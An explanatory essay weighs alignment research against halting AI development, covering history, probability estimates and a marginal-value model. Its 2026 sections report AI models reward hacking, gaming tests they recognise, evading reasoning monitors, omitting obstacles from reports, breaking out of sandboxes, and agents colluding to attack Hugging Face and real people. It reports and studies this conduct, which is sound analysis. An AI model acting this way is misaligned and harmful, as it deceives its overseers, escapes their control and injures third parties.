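# Friendly AI or No AI: What to Pursue When Alignment Looks Unlikely to Succeed

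## What are the two strategies, and where does the question come from?

Friendly AI is highly capable artificial intelligence whose behaviour is reliably good for humanity. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the phrase into use around 2000, and most researchers now say "aligned AI" for much the same thing. Alignment research is the technical work of making AI systems pursue what people intend and checking that they do. It matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at almost every intellectual task, because people might be unable to correct such a system once it is running.

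The standard illustration of what can go wrong comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and is repeated in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023). People build an AI to manufacture paperclips, and it uses people as raw material. It does this without malice, because it is pursuing the goal its builders gave it, and that goal leaves out all their reasons for wanting paperclips. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critical 2012 essay about the first organisation to work on the problem, lays out the general argument that an AI vastly more intelligent than humans may arrive within 20 to 100 years. Such an AI will probably try to maximise some measure of value, and it will be able to reshape the world to do so whether or not humans object. A great deal then depends on whether that measure roughly matches what humans want.

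Suppose that alignment research will probably not succeed before someone can build superintelligence. One response is to continue the research anyway, since a small chance of success may be the best available. Another is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, either temporarily or permanently. That looks hard too, because competing companies and governments would have to cooperate. So we may well have to choose between two plans that will each probably fail.

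### Kinds of halt

"Halt" is the general word for an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI. Proposals differ on when the stop would begin and what would end it. A slowdown falls short of a halt, but people often propose the two together.

| Policy | What it stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Nothing outright; development goes on at a lower speed | A decision to lift the limits |
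| Conditional pause | Nothing at first; then, once AI systems reach a stated level of danger, work on more capable ones | A set date or a stated condition, such as evidence of safety |
| Pause | Work on more capable AI, from the day the pause takes effect | A set date or a stated condition |
| Ban | The same work; the broadest versions also cover research | Nothing planned; only repeal or collapse |

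All four can leave existing AI systems in use. The categories also overlap. A pause that lasts until someone shows that superintelligence is safe amounts to a ban if no one ever does. A conditional pause is of little use unless people can measure the danger that should trigger it.

### Whose decision?

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Some ask what humanity should do if it could act as one, which depends on which future is best. Others ask what a government or laboratory should do when its rivals are also choosing and its own restraint may only change who builds advanced AI first. Still others ask what a single researcher or donor should do with a career or a sum of money, which depends on what that small effort would change.

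The best strategy for humanity as a whole may not be the best one for a smaller group or an individual. In the discussion under *Relitigating the race to build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025), one participant holds that no one should build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can), but that if somebody is going to build it regardless, building it first might be right for a group that has a design it knows to be aligned. These claims are consistent because the first is about what humanity should do as a collective, and that collective may not exist. Similarly, a donor who would vote for a worldwide ban tomorrow might still fund alignment research if an extra donation would not bring the ban any closer. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a 2012 post on the online forum LessWrong, separates the two questions to some extent. It covers which direction to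 nudge the future in, and lists separately how philanthropists can buy the most risk reduction.

### Joy's proposal and the first replies

The case for stopping reached a wide public before the case for friendly AI did. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology in a *Wired* magazine article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for the intelligent robots that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was forecasting. These fields frightened him because their products could copy themselves, and because small groups could make them from knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons need. He considered escape into space and defensive shields but rejected both, and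 thought the shields would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. That left what he called relinquishment, a broad ban that would limit the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's precedent was biological weapons. The United States had given them up unilaterally, reasoning that rogue states and terrorists could easily copy weapons that had taken enormous effort to invent. Treaties then banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Joy recognized that compliance would be harder to verify for these technologies, because they were far more commercial than military and forbidden work can resemble legitimate work. Verification would have to run on an unprecedented scale, against the resistance of companies and private citizens. He called the problem difficult but solvable, though he proposed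 little beyond transparency, new protections for intellectual property, and scientists with the courage to report violations.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered the same year that the developments were inevitable, and proposed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

Yudkowsky's answer was more elaborate, and it framed the question for the people who later founded the field of alignment. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. By Dai's account, its original aim was to reach AGI as fast as possible, in the belief that it would have good values by default. By the time he wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he thought designers would have to work to give AGI good values, but he still wanted it early, and before nanotechnology. Joy's article had said that "we" must relinquish AI, which Yudkowsky wrote assumes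 a social unity that humanity does not have. A humanity united enough to relinquish AI could more easily end world hunger. At most, he thought, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. Computing power would keep getting cheaper, and AI would come within reach of noncompliant nations, then noncompliant factions, and eventually "a lone hacker in a basement". He wrote that anyone who claimed to be able to turn the planet away from computing should first, as a test, rid it of nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

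He also argued that a failed attempt would do harm. A political movement against AI would drive research out of public view and cripple the spread of ideas about safety. It would also give the lead to people who ignored the rules, who would be less likely to care about friendliness. He expected advocates of relinquishment to miss these harms because they would not plan for failure. His alternative was to pick the technology one likes and speed it up. That approach helps from the first supporter onwards, whereas a ban does nothing until its backers have enough political power to impose it.

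The forecast about basements has not come true so far. The most capable systems are still built in data centres that only a few organisations can afford. The point about thresholds has held up better. But it concerns what a small group should do with its effort, and a reader can accept it without accepting the much stronger claim Yudkowsky made alongside it, that relinquishment was close to impossible for anybody.

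### "I'm not ready"

Yudkowsky's confidence in going ahead did not last. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes looking back in late 2002 at his 1997 AI proposals and seeing that they would have been catastrophic if anyone had carried them out. He had built careful arguments for continuing at full speed, and had told himself that they allowed for the risk of a fundamental mistake. He had missed that the best available project may still not be good enough. Only a rule against proceeding until he knew it was safe could have saved him. He thought AI researchers found "I'm not ready" very hard to say because saying it lowers their status.

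This is an argument for a halt by one project only. In the comments under the essay, a commenter whom a later reply addresses as Shane Legg (who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind in 2010) summarised the plan as solving friendliness first and only then building a powerful AI. He expected somebody else to build the first powerful AI before the careful project had solved friendliness, so the careful project would probably lose. He also doubted that anyone could solve friendliness without a concrete AI design to work on. The reply was that speed doesn't help a project that does not know its plan ends well, because building an unfriendly AI first only makes the disaster happen sooner.

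Both of them had a point, but neither explained what would restrain the careless. If the careless win the race and destroy the world, restraint by the careful saves nobody. Another commenter in the same thread argued that friendly AI would be much better than no AI, but that the difference between friendly and unfriendly AI is far larger. The commenter meant this as a reason to put safety ahead of speed. But the same ranking implies that a world with no AI keeps most of what an unfriendly one would destroy, which makes "no AI" a serious second choice for anyone who thinks friendly AI is unlikely.

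Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes, sorted strategies by how many people they need: everyone, a majority, or a small group acting alone. He thought a majority strategy can sometimes work, given decades to build a movement. The chapter also described a possible first-mover effect, in which the outcome for all life descended from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first passes some threshold of intelligence. A later LessWrong essay, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, describes the two options this leaves. Either nobody anywhere builds an unaligned AI, or the people with the best chance of building an aligned one have to build it first. Yudkowsky's institute pursued the second option.

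### "Then promote the ban"

By 2010 the institute had settled on friendly AI as its answer to Joy. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues cited his proposal but chose friendly AI because they judged that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce.

At about the same time, in July 2010, a LessWrong commenter raised the opposite case as a hypothetical. The comment appeared under *One reason why capitalism is much maligned*, where people were discussing whether the Singularity Institute might be doing more harm than good. The commenter suggested that friendly AI might be impossible, that the only hope might be to avoid superhuman AI altogether, and that AI might improve itself slowly enough to make this realistic. An almost friendly AI might also be more dangerous than a plainly hostile one, because people would be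 less likely to destroy it in time. Another commenter answered that a sane version of the institute should then work this out, publish the argument and try to promote a ban on AI. They added that friendly AI had to be possible in principle, but that building it might be harder than for humanity to "grow up for itself". Another reply objected that nobody gets far by stacking up unlikely assumptions until the conclusion follows.

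A ban can make sense without the hypothetical's assumption that friendly AI is impossible. Friendly AI only has to be unlikely enough to be ready in time, compared with the chance that a ban would hold. Two years later, a commenter under *AI Risk and Opportunity* who worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute came close to making this point. He thought that friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time and that attempts to stop people building dangerous AI were also unlikely to succeed. He recommended looking for other routes, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions. When he proposed steering dangerous projects towards oracles, someone replied that the right thing might be to push them not to build AGI at all, but the suggestion went no further.

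Few people took up the No AI strategy. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, observes that many writers on the subject seem to believe that people will invent anything they can, so prevention is pointless. He finds this odd in people who expect AI to endanger the species, since the natural response would be to treat AI research like work on chemical or biological weapons. He also points out that genetically modified, superintelligent tapirs look no more impossible than superintelligent computers, yet nobody worries about them. The comparison is limited, because nobody stands to make a fortune from tapirs. But it does show that a technology isn't inevitable just because it is possible. The argument for inevitability has to rest on incentives, which laws and treaties can change. Even a technology that is certain to come some day can come later, under better conditions.

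Sparrow's explanation is probably incomplete. Yudkowsky had given reasons, about cheap computing and defecting states, that do not depend on the maxim. The community was also small, technically minded and without political influence, and many of its members badly wanted the future that friendly AI was supposed to bring. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky admits that his love of technology had long kept the possibility of failure from seeming real to him.

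Dai, who had argued against the institute's plan as early as 2004, thinks it was a mistake even given what was known at the time, because a small team working fast and in secret could not have checked its own reasoning well enough. Cryptographers work on a much simpler problem, and they have still found false hidden assumptions in security proofs that had been published and open to rivals' scrutiny for years. One critic of Dai's post answers that somebody was going to build superintelligence anyway, and that a large official project would probably have done no better than the institute.

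### Where people stand now

People who would halt first have different reasons. Yudkowsky now takes this position, with his co-author Nate Soares, because he expects superintelligence built by anything like current methods to kill everyone. His institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has also come to favor a halt. Sparrow would want a halt even if alignment worked. He draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, however kindly that power is used. A friendly superintelligence would have that power over everybody, so humans would live like pets with a good owner. Alignment research could answer this objection only if it also left humans able to overrule the machine.

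Mitchell Porter, writing on LessWrong, shares much of Sparrow's forecast but puts alignment first. He does not know how likely extinction is, but thinks it almost certain that superintelligence will rule the world. He works on giving it humane values because no mechanism exists that could stop the race, and superintelligence may be so close that there is no time to build one. The two men disagree mostly about feasibility and timing.

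Others want both. The critic who defended the institute against Dai also says people should try to delay superintelligence where they can, although he expects someone to build it eventually. On this view, delay and technical work are parts of one plan, and the remaining question is how to divide money, people and political attention between them.

The last group would build AGI soon despite the risk. One argument for doing so, described in *Against racing to AGI* by Leonard Dung and a co-author, is that powerful nations and other leading developers serve their own interests by reaching AGI before their competitors. The paper opposes this argument on the grounds that it understates the dangers, overstates what the winner would gain, and ignores the alternatives to racing. Others in this group think the danger is manageable. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025),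 a survey of AI experts, found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Respondents also rated the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those who wanted AGI soon gave it an average of 3.4, while those who thought nobody should ever build AGI gave it 1.8. This correlation can't show which belief came first, but it suggests that the disagreement over whether to build AGI is partly about whether people could turn it off.

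## How improbable does friendly AI look?

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known case for pessimism in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are nearly certain that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence with today's methods and understanding. Many alignment researchers think the danger is real but that catastrophe is far less likely, and a few expect ordinary engineering to deal with the danger.

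### The case that alignment will fail

The pessimists' argument has five steps, and doubting any one of them is a reason to doubt the conclusion. The first is that AI will not stop near the human level. *The Problem*, an essay that sets out MIRI's position, points to the record of automation. Once people find a way to automate a computational task, computers generally end up doing it far better and faster than people can, and on a much larger scale. Mathematics is a recent example. The Romanian news site HotNews.ro reported in *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem că modelele* that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for 167 years.

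Training does not let developers choose an AI's goals. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure repeatedly changes those numbers to improve the output's score. Nobody can read the resulting goals off the numbers. Developers cannot infer them from a good score either, because many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training. The differences between those goals may show only when the AI has options it never had in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, and their descendants now buy sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy.

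The scoring can also be wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Claude Mythos Preview after its researchers noticed unwanted behaviour. HotNews.ro reports that an internal review later flagged problems in more than 10% of the model's active training environments. The problems included opportunities to cheat, and training in such an environment rewards cheating.

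For the argument to work, small errors in the AI's goals must also matter a great deal. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models this step formally. In the model, the world can be in any of N states. A function f gives each state's value to humans, from 0 to 1, and a function g gives its value to the AI. Training guarantees only that f and g disagree on at most a fraction β of the states. The AI then shifts probability towards the states that g rates highest, and its power to do this grows without limit. A catastrophic g is one for which this always drives human value down to its lowest possible level. The paper proves that if humans rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic g can pass the training test whenever β is at least 1/N, which is enough to allow one wrongly rated state.

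Their example is a railway junction with two switches, which give four possible settings. One of these makes two trains collide. An AI can agree with the humans about the three safe settings, rate the collision as best, and still meet a standard of at most 25% disagreement. Each added switch doubles the number of settings. With 20 switches there are more than a million, so to rule out a single such error, the standard would have to allow less than one error in a million.

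The theorem shows that a catastrophic g can exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Errors in real training are not selected to be as harmful as possible. The result also depends on unlimited optimisation. The paper presents it as a reason to design AIs that optimise less, such as quantilizers, which choose among the better actions instead of always taking the best.

The argument also needs a reason why an AI with slightly wrong goals would harm people. As in the paperclip example, the reason is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. *ASI will likely be misaligned*, a short essay on a personal website, points out that humans occupy land an AI could use for computers and power plants. Humans might also try to switch the AI off.

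The last claim is that the first critical attempt has to succeed. Engineers usually make a new technology safe by letting it fail and then repairing it, and they can do that with weak AIs. But at some point an AI becomes able to overpower everyone. Its developers' methods have to work on that AI, although they could only test them on weaker ones, and if the methods fail, nobody survives to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch, and which even experienced space agencies still sometimes lose.

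### The case for optimism

Optimists point to existing models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, seem to him pretty well aligned. He compares what the model Claude 3 Opus would want if it knew more and reflected longer with what a median human would want under the same conditions. He thinks the choice would be close, but he would probably pick Claude. The models learned a great deal about human values from human writing, so nobody had to write those values in code to get this far.

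The wide variation between models suggests that developers can also do a lot to reduce bad behaviour when they try. The safety company Gray Swan measured reward hacking, which is when a model exploits loopholes to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

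Optimists reply to the argument about the first critical attempt that there may be no single leap. AI is taking years to pass through the human range, and each generation is only somewhat more capable than the last. If one generation is aligned, people can use it to monitor and help train the next, and then repeat the process. The starting point need not be perfect. A commenter under *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* imagines a first model that is imperfectly aligned but wants to improve and treats its faults as bad habits to break. Researchers can meanwhile practise on "model organisms", small set-ups in which they provoke misalignment in real models and try to fix it. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Hubinger values these because they let researchers fail and try again.

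Yet Hubinger remains very worried, because he thinks the hard part still lies ahead. He expects developers to succeed if alignment only requires them to train away faults that are easy to detect. The steam-engine essay disputes even that, arguing that people who do not take extinction seriously can fail at an easy problem. Using each generation of AI to align the next only works if people can tell whether the current one is aligned. If it merely looks aligned, they will be relying on a misaligned system to train and check its successor.

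### Test results and incidents in 2026

Anthropic's models improved quickly on a sandbox test during 2026. The company put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computer environment) and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which a model could solve only by breaking out. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1% (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as "low", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees. The company's rating had been "very low" until its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised it to "low" after the incidents of the summer.

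OpenAI's results changed less. Its November system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind, because he expects alignment to get harder and the tests to become more misleading.

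Good scores are weaker evidence of alignment if a model behaves well because it suspects a test, and suspicion is growing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being tested, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this without changing its behavior, and Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases where the behavior did change. Its figures appear to show that awareness of the test shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic says little about which way those choices changed, or by how much.

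*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment on Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model. In an environment that tempts models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when an added sentence said that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work in one environment. But Fable 5.2 had also scored close to zero on most of peralice's other traps and still cheated on an ordinary task with a flawed grader, so part of its improvement may come from recognising traps.

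Tests can make a model look worse than it is, even when the model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about the test itself, but respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the scores are still useful, at least for comparing models. However, OpenAI warns that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

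None of this would reveal much about a model that was hiding bad goals. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, argues that developers should not expect to catch such a model if it is good enough at noticing tests and at controlling what its written reasoning gives away. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot yet guarantee that models will behave as intended. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

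There were also serious failures that year. In July, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, some of the agents being tested (AIs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, although they recognised that it fell outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Many of them had received, by mistake, tasks that nobody could complete honestly.

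That same month, in a test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often concluded, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

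Neither case is evidence that an AI wanted to hurt anyone. But the Hugging Face attack fits the pessimists' account of training rather well, because the agents pursued a high score by means their developers never intended. The AISI result weakens the hope that models will behave well because they understand human values, since Mythos 5 could give the right answer about harm and then act against it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, as Mother Jones reported in *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). That is a personal impression, and the investigators had to rely on one of the models involved to read the records. They were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied to them.

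The later sandbox results support the optimists, since they suggest that developers can train some of this behaviour away within months. But nobody can yet measure well how much of the tendency they removed and how much the models merely stopped showing during tests.

### Probability estimates

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger. According to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10% and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Nairobi Law Monthly reports that he called the risk from existing models low but worried that AI might soon begin to improve itself. The 2026 International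 AI Safety Report similarly found, in Business Today's summary, that current systems are getting closer to the abilities that could cause a loss of control but are still far from having them.

Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees at AI companies are generally more concerned, according to Common Dreams. But safety researchers aren't a random sample, since many of them probably chose the job because they were already worried. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a broader sample of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and their median estimates were lower.

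| Who | Estimate | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Near certainty | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, April 2024 | More than 50% | "The existential threat", with no date |
| Hinton, on what he would tell governments | 10% | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
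| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Median 5% | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023, narrower question | Median 10% | The same outcome, but only through human inability to control AI |

These figures are estimates of different probabilities. Misalignment risk is the probability that superintelligence, if people build it at a given time, escapes human control with catastrophic results. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate something close to that. Hubinger's figure doesn't assume that superintelligence is built, so it also accounts for the chance that nobody builds it in the next decade, or that governments prevent it. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, and puts the total risk over that time at 10%, implies a misalignment risk of about 20%.

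Wording matters even within one survey. In the AI Impacts results, the median was higher for the narrower question, which asked about loss of control. One person couldn't consistently give both median answers, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. But different respondents answered the two questions, and probably few of them had a firm number in mind. Hinton's two figures, both of which appear in *The Problem*, differ for another reason. He has explained elsewhere that his lower estimates take into account the opinions of colleagues who worry less than he does.

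People also disagree about how the steps of the argument combine. Someone who gives each of the pessimists' five steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 17% for the conclusion. Someone who gives each step 95% gets 77%. Moderate differences about each step can therefore produce a large difference in the conclusion. Pessimists object to multiplying the steps this way because disaster might come by a route that skips one of them. They prefer to multiply the chances of the separate things that have to go right, which gives a low chance of survival. There is no record of past superintelligences to show which approach works better.

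Most of these estimates put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or less. Another commenter on the steam-engine essay thinks most alignment researchers would call the current plan's risk unacceptably high, but says this is very different from expecting the plan to fail. Friendly AI could be unlikely even if extinction is too. A 10% chance of extinction does not imply a 90% chance of friendly AI, because the other 90% includes futures in which nobody builds superintelligence and futures in which people survive under an AI that is not reliably good for them.

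### Three meanings of "improbable"

Someone who calls friendly AI improbable may mean only that it is unlikely at the present pace. Most warnings from inside AI companies take this form. Hubinger wrote that no plan exists *yet*. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, he argued that risk prevention needed time to keep up, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams. Some researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have asked whether training more capable models should wait for better safety methods, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. If pace is the problem, the remedy is more time, and friendly AI remains the aim, because a delay would be wasted if alignment research were abandoned.

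A stronger claim is that friendly AI would remain unlikely even with decades more work. HotNews.ro reports that some employees of the same companies would like them to stop training smarter models for good, though others think the technical problems can eventually be solved. Yudkowsky's history gives the stronger claim some support, because his institute worked on friendly AI for about two decades and ended up favouring a halt. The argument about the first critical attempt also supports it, since decades of practice on weak AIs might not show what a much stronger one will do. But for most of those two decades the field was tiny and had no capable models to study, so its early failures are weak evidence of what a large field could do with capable models. Anyone who accepts the stronger claim has good reason to stop aiming at friendly AI, since delay would hardly improve its chances.

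Friendly AI might also be impossible in principle, but nobody has proved this. The theorems of Cross and colleagues do not prove it, because in their model an AI whose values exactly match human values passes every test and is safe. The theorems only count against trusting an approximate match. Computability theory rules out a general procedure for deciding whether any given program will ever do harm, but developers do not need one, because they could choose to build only a program they can check. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim impossibility either, since they limit their thesis to current methods and current understanding.

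If friendly AI were proved impossible, the search for it would end, and alignment researchers could at most try to limit the damage. Without such a proof, anyone arguing for giving up on it has to show that decades of further work would probably fail too, or raise an objection like Sparrow's, which would apply even if alignment succeeded.

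## How do you compare two plans that will each probably fail?

Someone who thinks that friendly AI probably won't be ready in time, and that a halt probably won't happen either, can decide where to put the next year of work by comparing the marginal value of work on each plan, which is how much one more unit of effort would change the chance of a good outcome. A plan's overall chance of success is a poor guide to this. For example, a campaign for a treaty might have a 30% chance that depends almost entirely on an election its supporters cannot influence, while a research project might have a 5% chance that two more good people would raise to 7%.

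### A model with three numbers

Let h be the chance of an effective halt, A the chance of a good outcome if the halt happens, and a the chance of a good outcome if it doesn't. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

P(good) = hA + (1 − h)a

Suppose h is 5%, A is 50% and a is 5%. Futures with a halt contribute 2.5 percentage points and futures without one contribute 4.75, so P is 7.25%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they would fit the views of someone who is pessimistic about both plans.

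If campaigners raise h by one point, P rises by A − a, or 0.45 points, because one more future in a hundred has a 50% chance of going well instead of 5%. If researchers raise a by one point instead, P rises by 1 − h, or 0.95 points, because their work helps in the 95 futures in a hundred that have no halt. Campaigners must therefore raise h by about 2.1 points to do as much good as researchers do by raising a by one point.

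This doesn't make alignment research the better investment, since one of h and a may be much easier to raise than the other. If a sum of money could raise h by 0.1 points or raise a by only 0.01, spending it on the campaign for a halt would do nearly five times as much good as spending it on alignment research. Nobody has measured these rates well, though how to divide money and people between the two strategies depends on them.

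The value of a point on h does not depend on h. Going from 1% to 2% is worth as much as going from 40% to 41%, so a halt's being unlikely is a reason to give up on it only if that also makes the next point harder to win. A low a, meanwhile, makes halting work more valuable, because the halt then replaces something worse. Other starting numbers give quite different comparisons:

| h | A | a | P(good) | One more point on h adds | One more point on a adds | How many times as far halting work must move its target |
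|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 5% | 7.25% | 0.45 | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 9.25% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 20% | 5% | 5.75% | 0.15 | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| 5% | 50% | 40% | 40.5% | 0.10 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 47.5% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.6 |

A point on h is worth more than a point on a only in the last row. That requires h + A to exceed 1 + a, which can happen only if a halt is already more likely than success without one.

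Most of the disagreement is about the gap between A and a. People who think friendly AI is improbable only because development is moving too fast will see a large gap, since a halt would give researchers the time they need. People who think decades of further work would also fail will see a small gap, unless they count a lasting world without superintelligence as a good outcome. Whether it counts as good is partly a question of values and depends on what people lose by waiting.

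Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives estimates that can replace the invented ones. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, a strong international agreement that slows development, and at 75% under Plan E, where almost nobody is trying to reduce the risk. If avoiding a takeover counts as a good outcome, A is 93% and a is 25%. With h at 5%, work toward a halt has to move its target 1.4 times as far. His estimate for Plan D, which is closer to the situation today, is about 45%, which raises the ratio to 2.5. He has since said that he expects political will to reduce the risk by less than these numbers imply. Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, even though Plan A is by far the safest. These views are consistent if Plan A is unlikely and hard to make more likely.

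The gap between A and a can also overstate the benefit of a halt. Governments able to agree on a halt would probably handle AI better than most even without one, so part of the gap comes from having such governments, not from the halt itself. A campaigner who narrowly persuades reluctant governments to halt should expect to gain less than the full gap.

So far the model treats the two kinds of work as separate, but alignment research done now would still be useful if a halt came later. Suppose a piece of research raises a by one point and A by k points. P then rises by (1 − h) + hk points. In the original example, that is 0.95 points if k = 0, 1.00 if k = 1 and 1.10 if k = 3. The differences are small because a halt is unlikely. If h were 50%, the gain would be 0.5 points if k = 0 and 2.0 if k = 3. People who expect a halt therefore have an extra reason to fund alignment research, provided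 the research would still be useful during one.

Work toward a halt can also raise or lower a. A failed campaign for a ban might leave useful safety rules behind. It might also give the lead to developers who ignore the rules, as Yudkowsky predicted in 2001. In the original example, a campaign that raised h by one point but lowered a by half a point would make P very slightly worse.

### Counting in log-odds

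Even a large relative improvement in a small chance adds few percentage points. In 2022, when he considered humanity's survival very unlikely, Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress in log-odds instead, as part of an attitude he called "death with dignity". The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49 and a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, so each doubling of the odds counts as the same amount of progress, one bit.

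Doubling the odds, which adds one bit, raises a 2% chance to 3.9% but a 50% chance to 67%. Getting from 2% to 50% takes between five and six doublings. If a project's chance is far below 2%, several doublings may not change the rounded percentage. Yudkowsky wanted people in that position to keep working and to take satisfaction in the bits they contributed rather than in survival, which they probably would not get.

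The proposal relies on an S-shaped curve of the chance of success against effort. If each unit of effort adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, the curve is nearly flat close to 0%, steep in the middle and nearly flat again close to 100%. Its slope at any chance p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 at 2% and 0.25 at 50%. The same small amount of effort therefore raises a 50% chance by about 13 times as many percentage points as a 2% chance.

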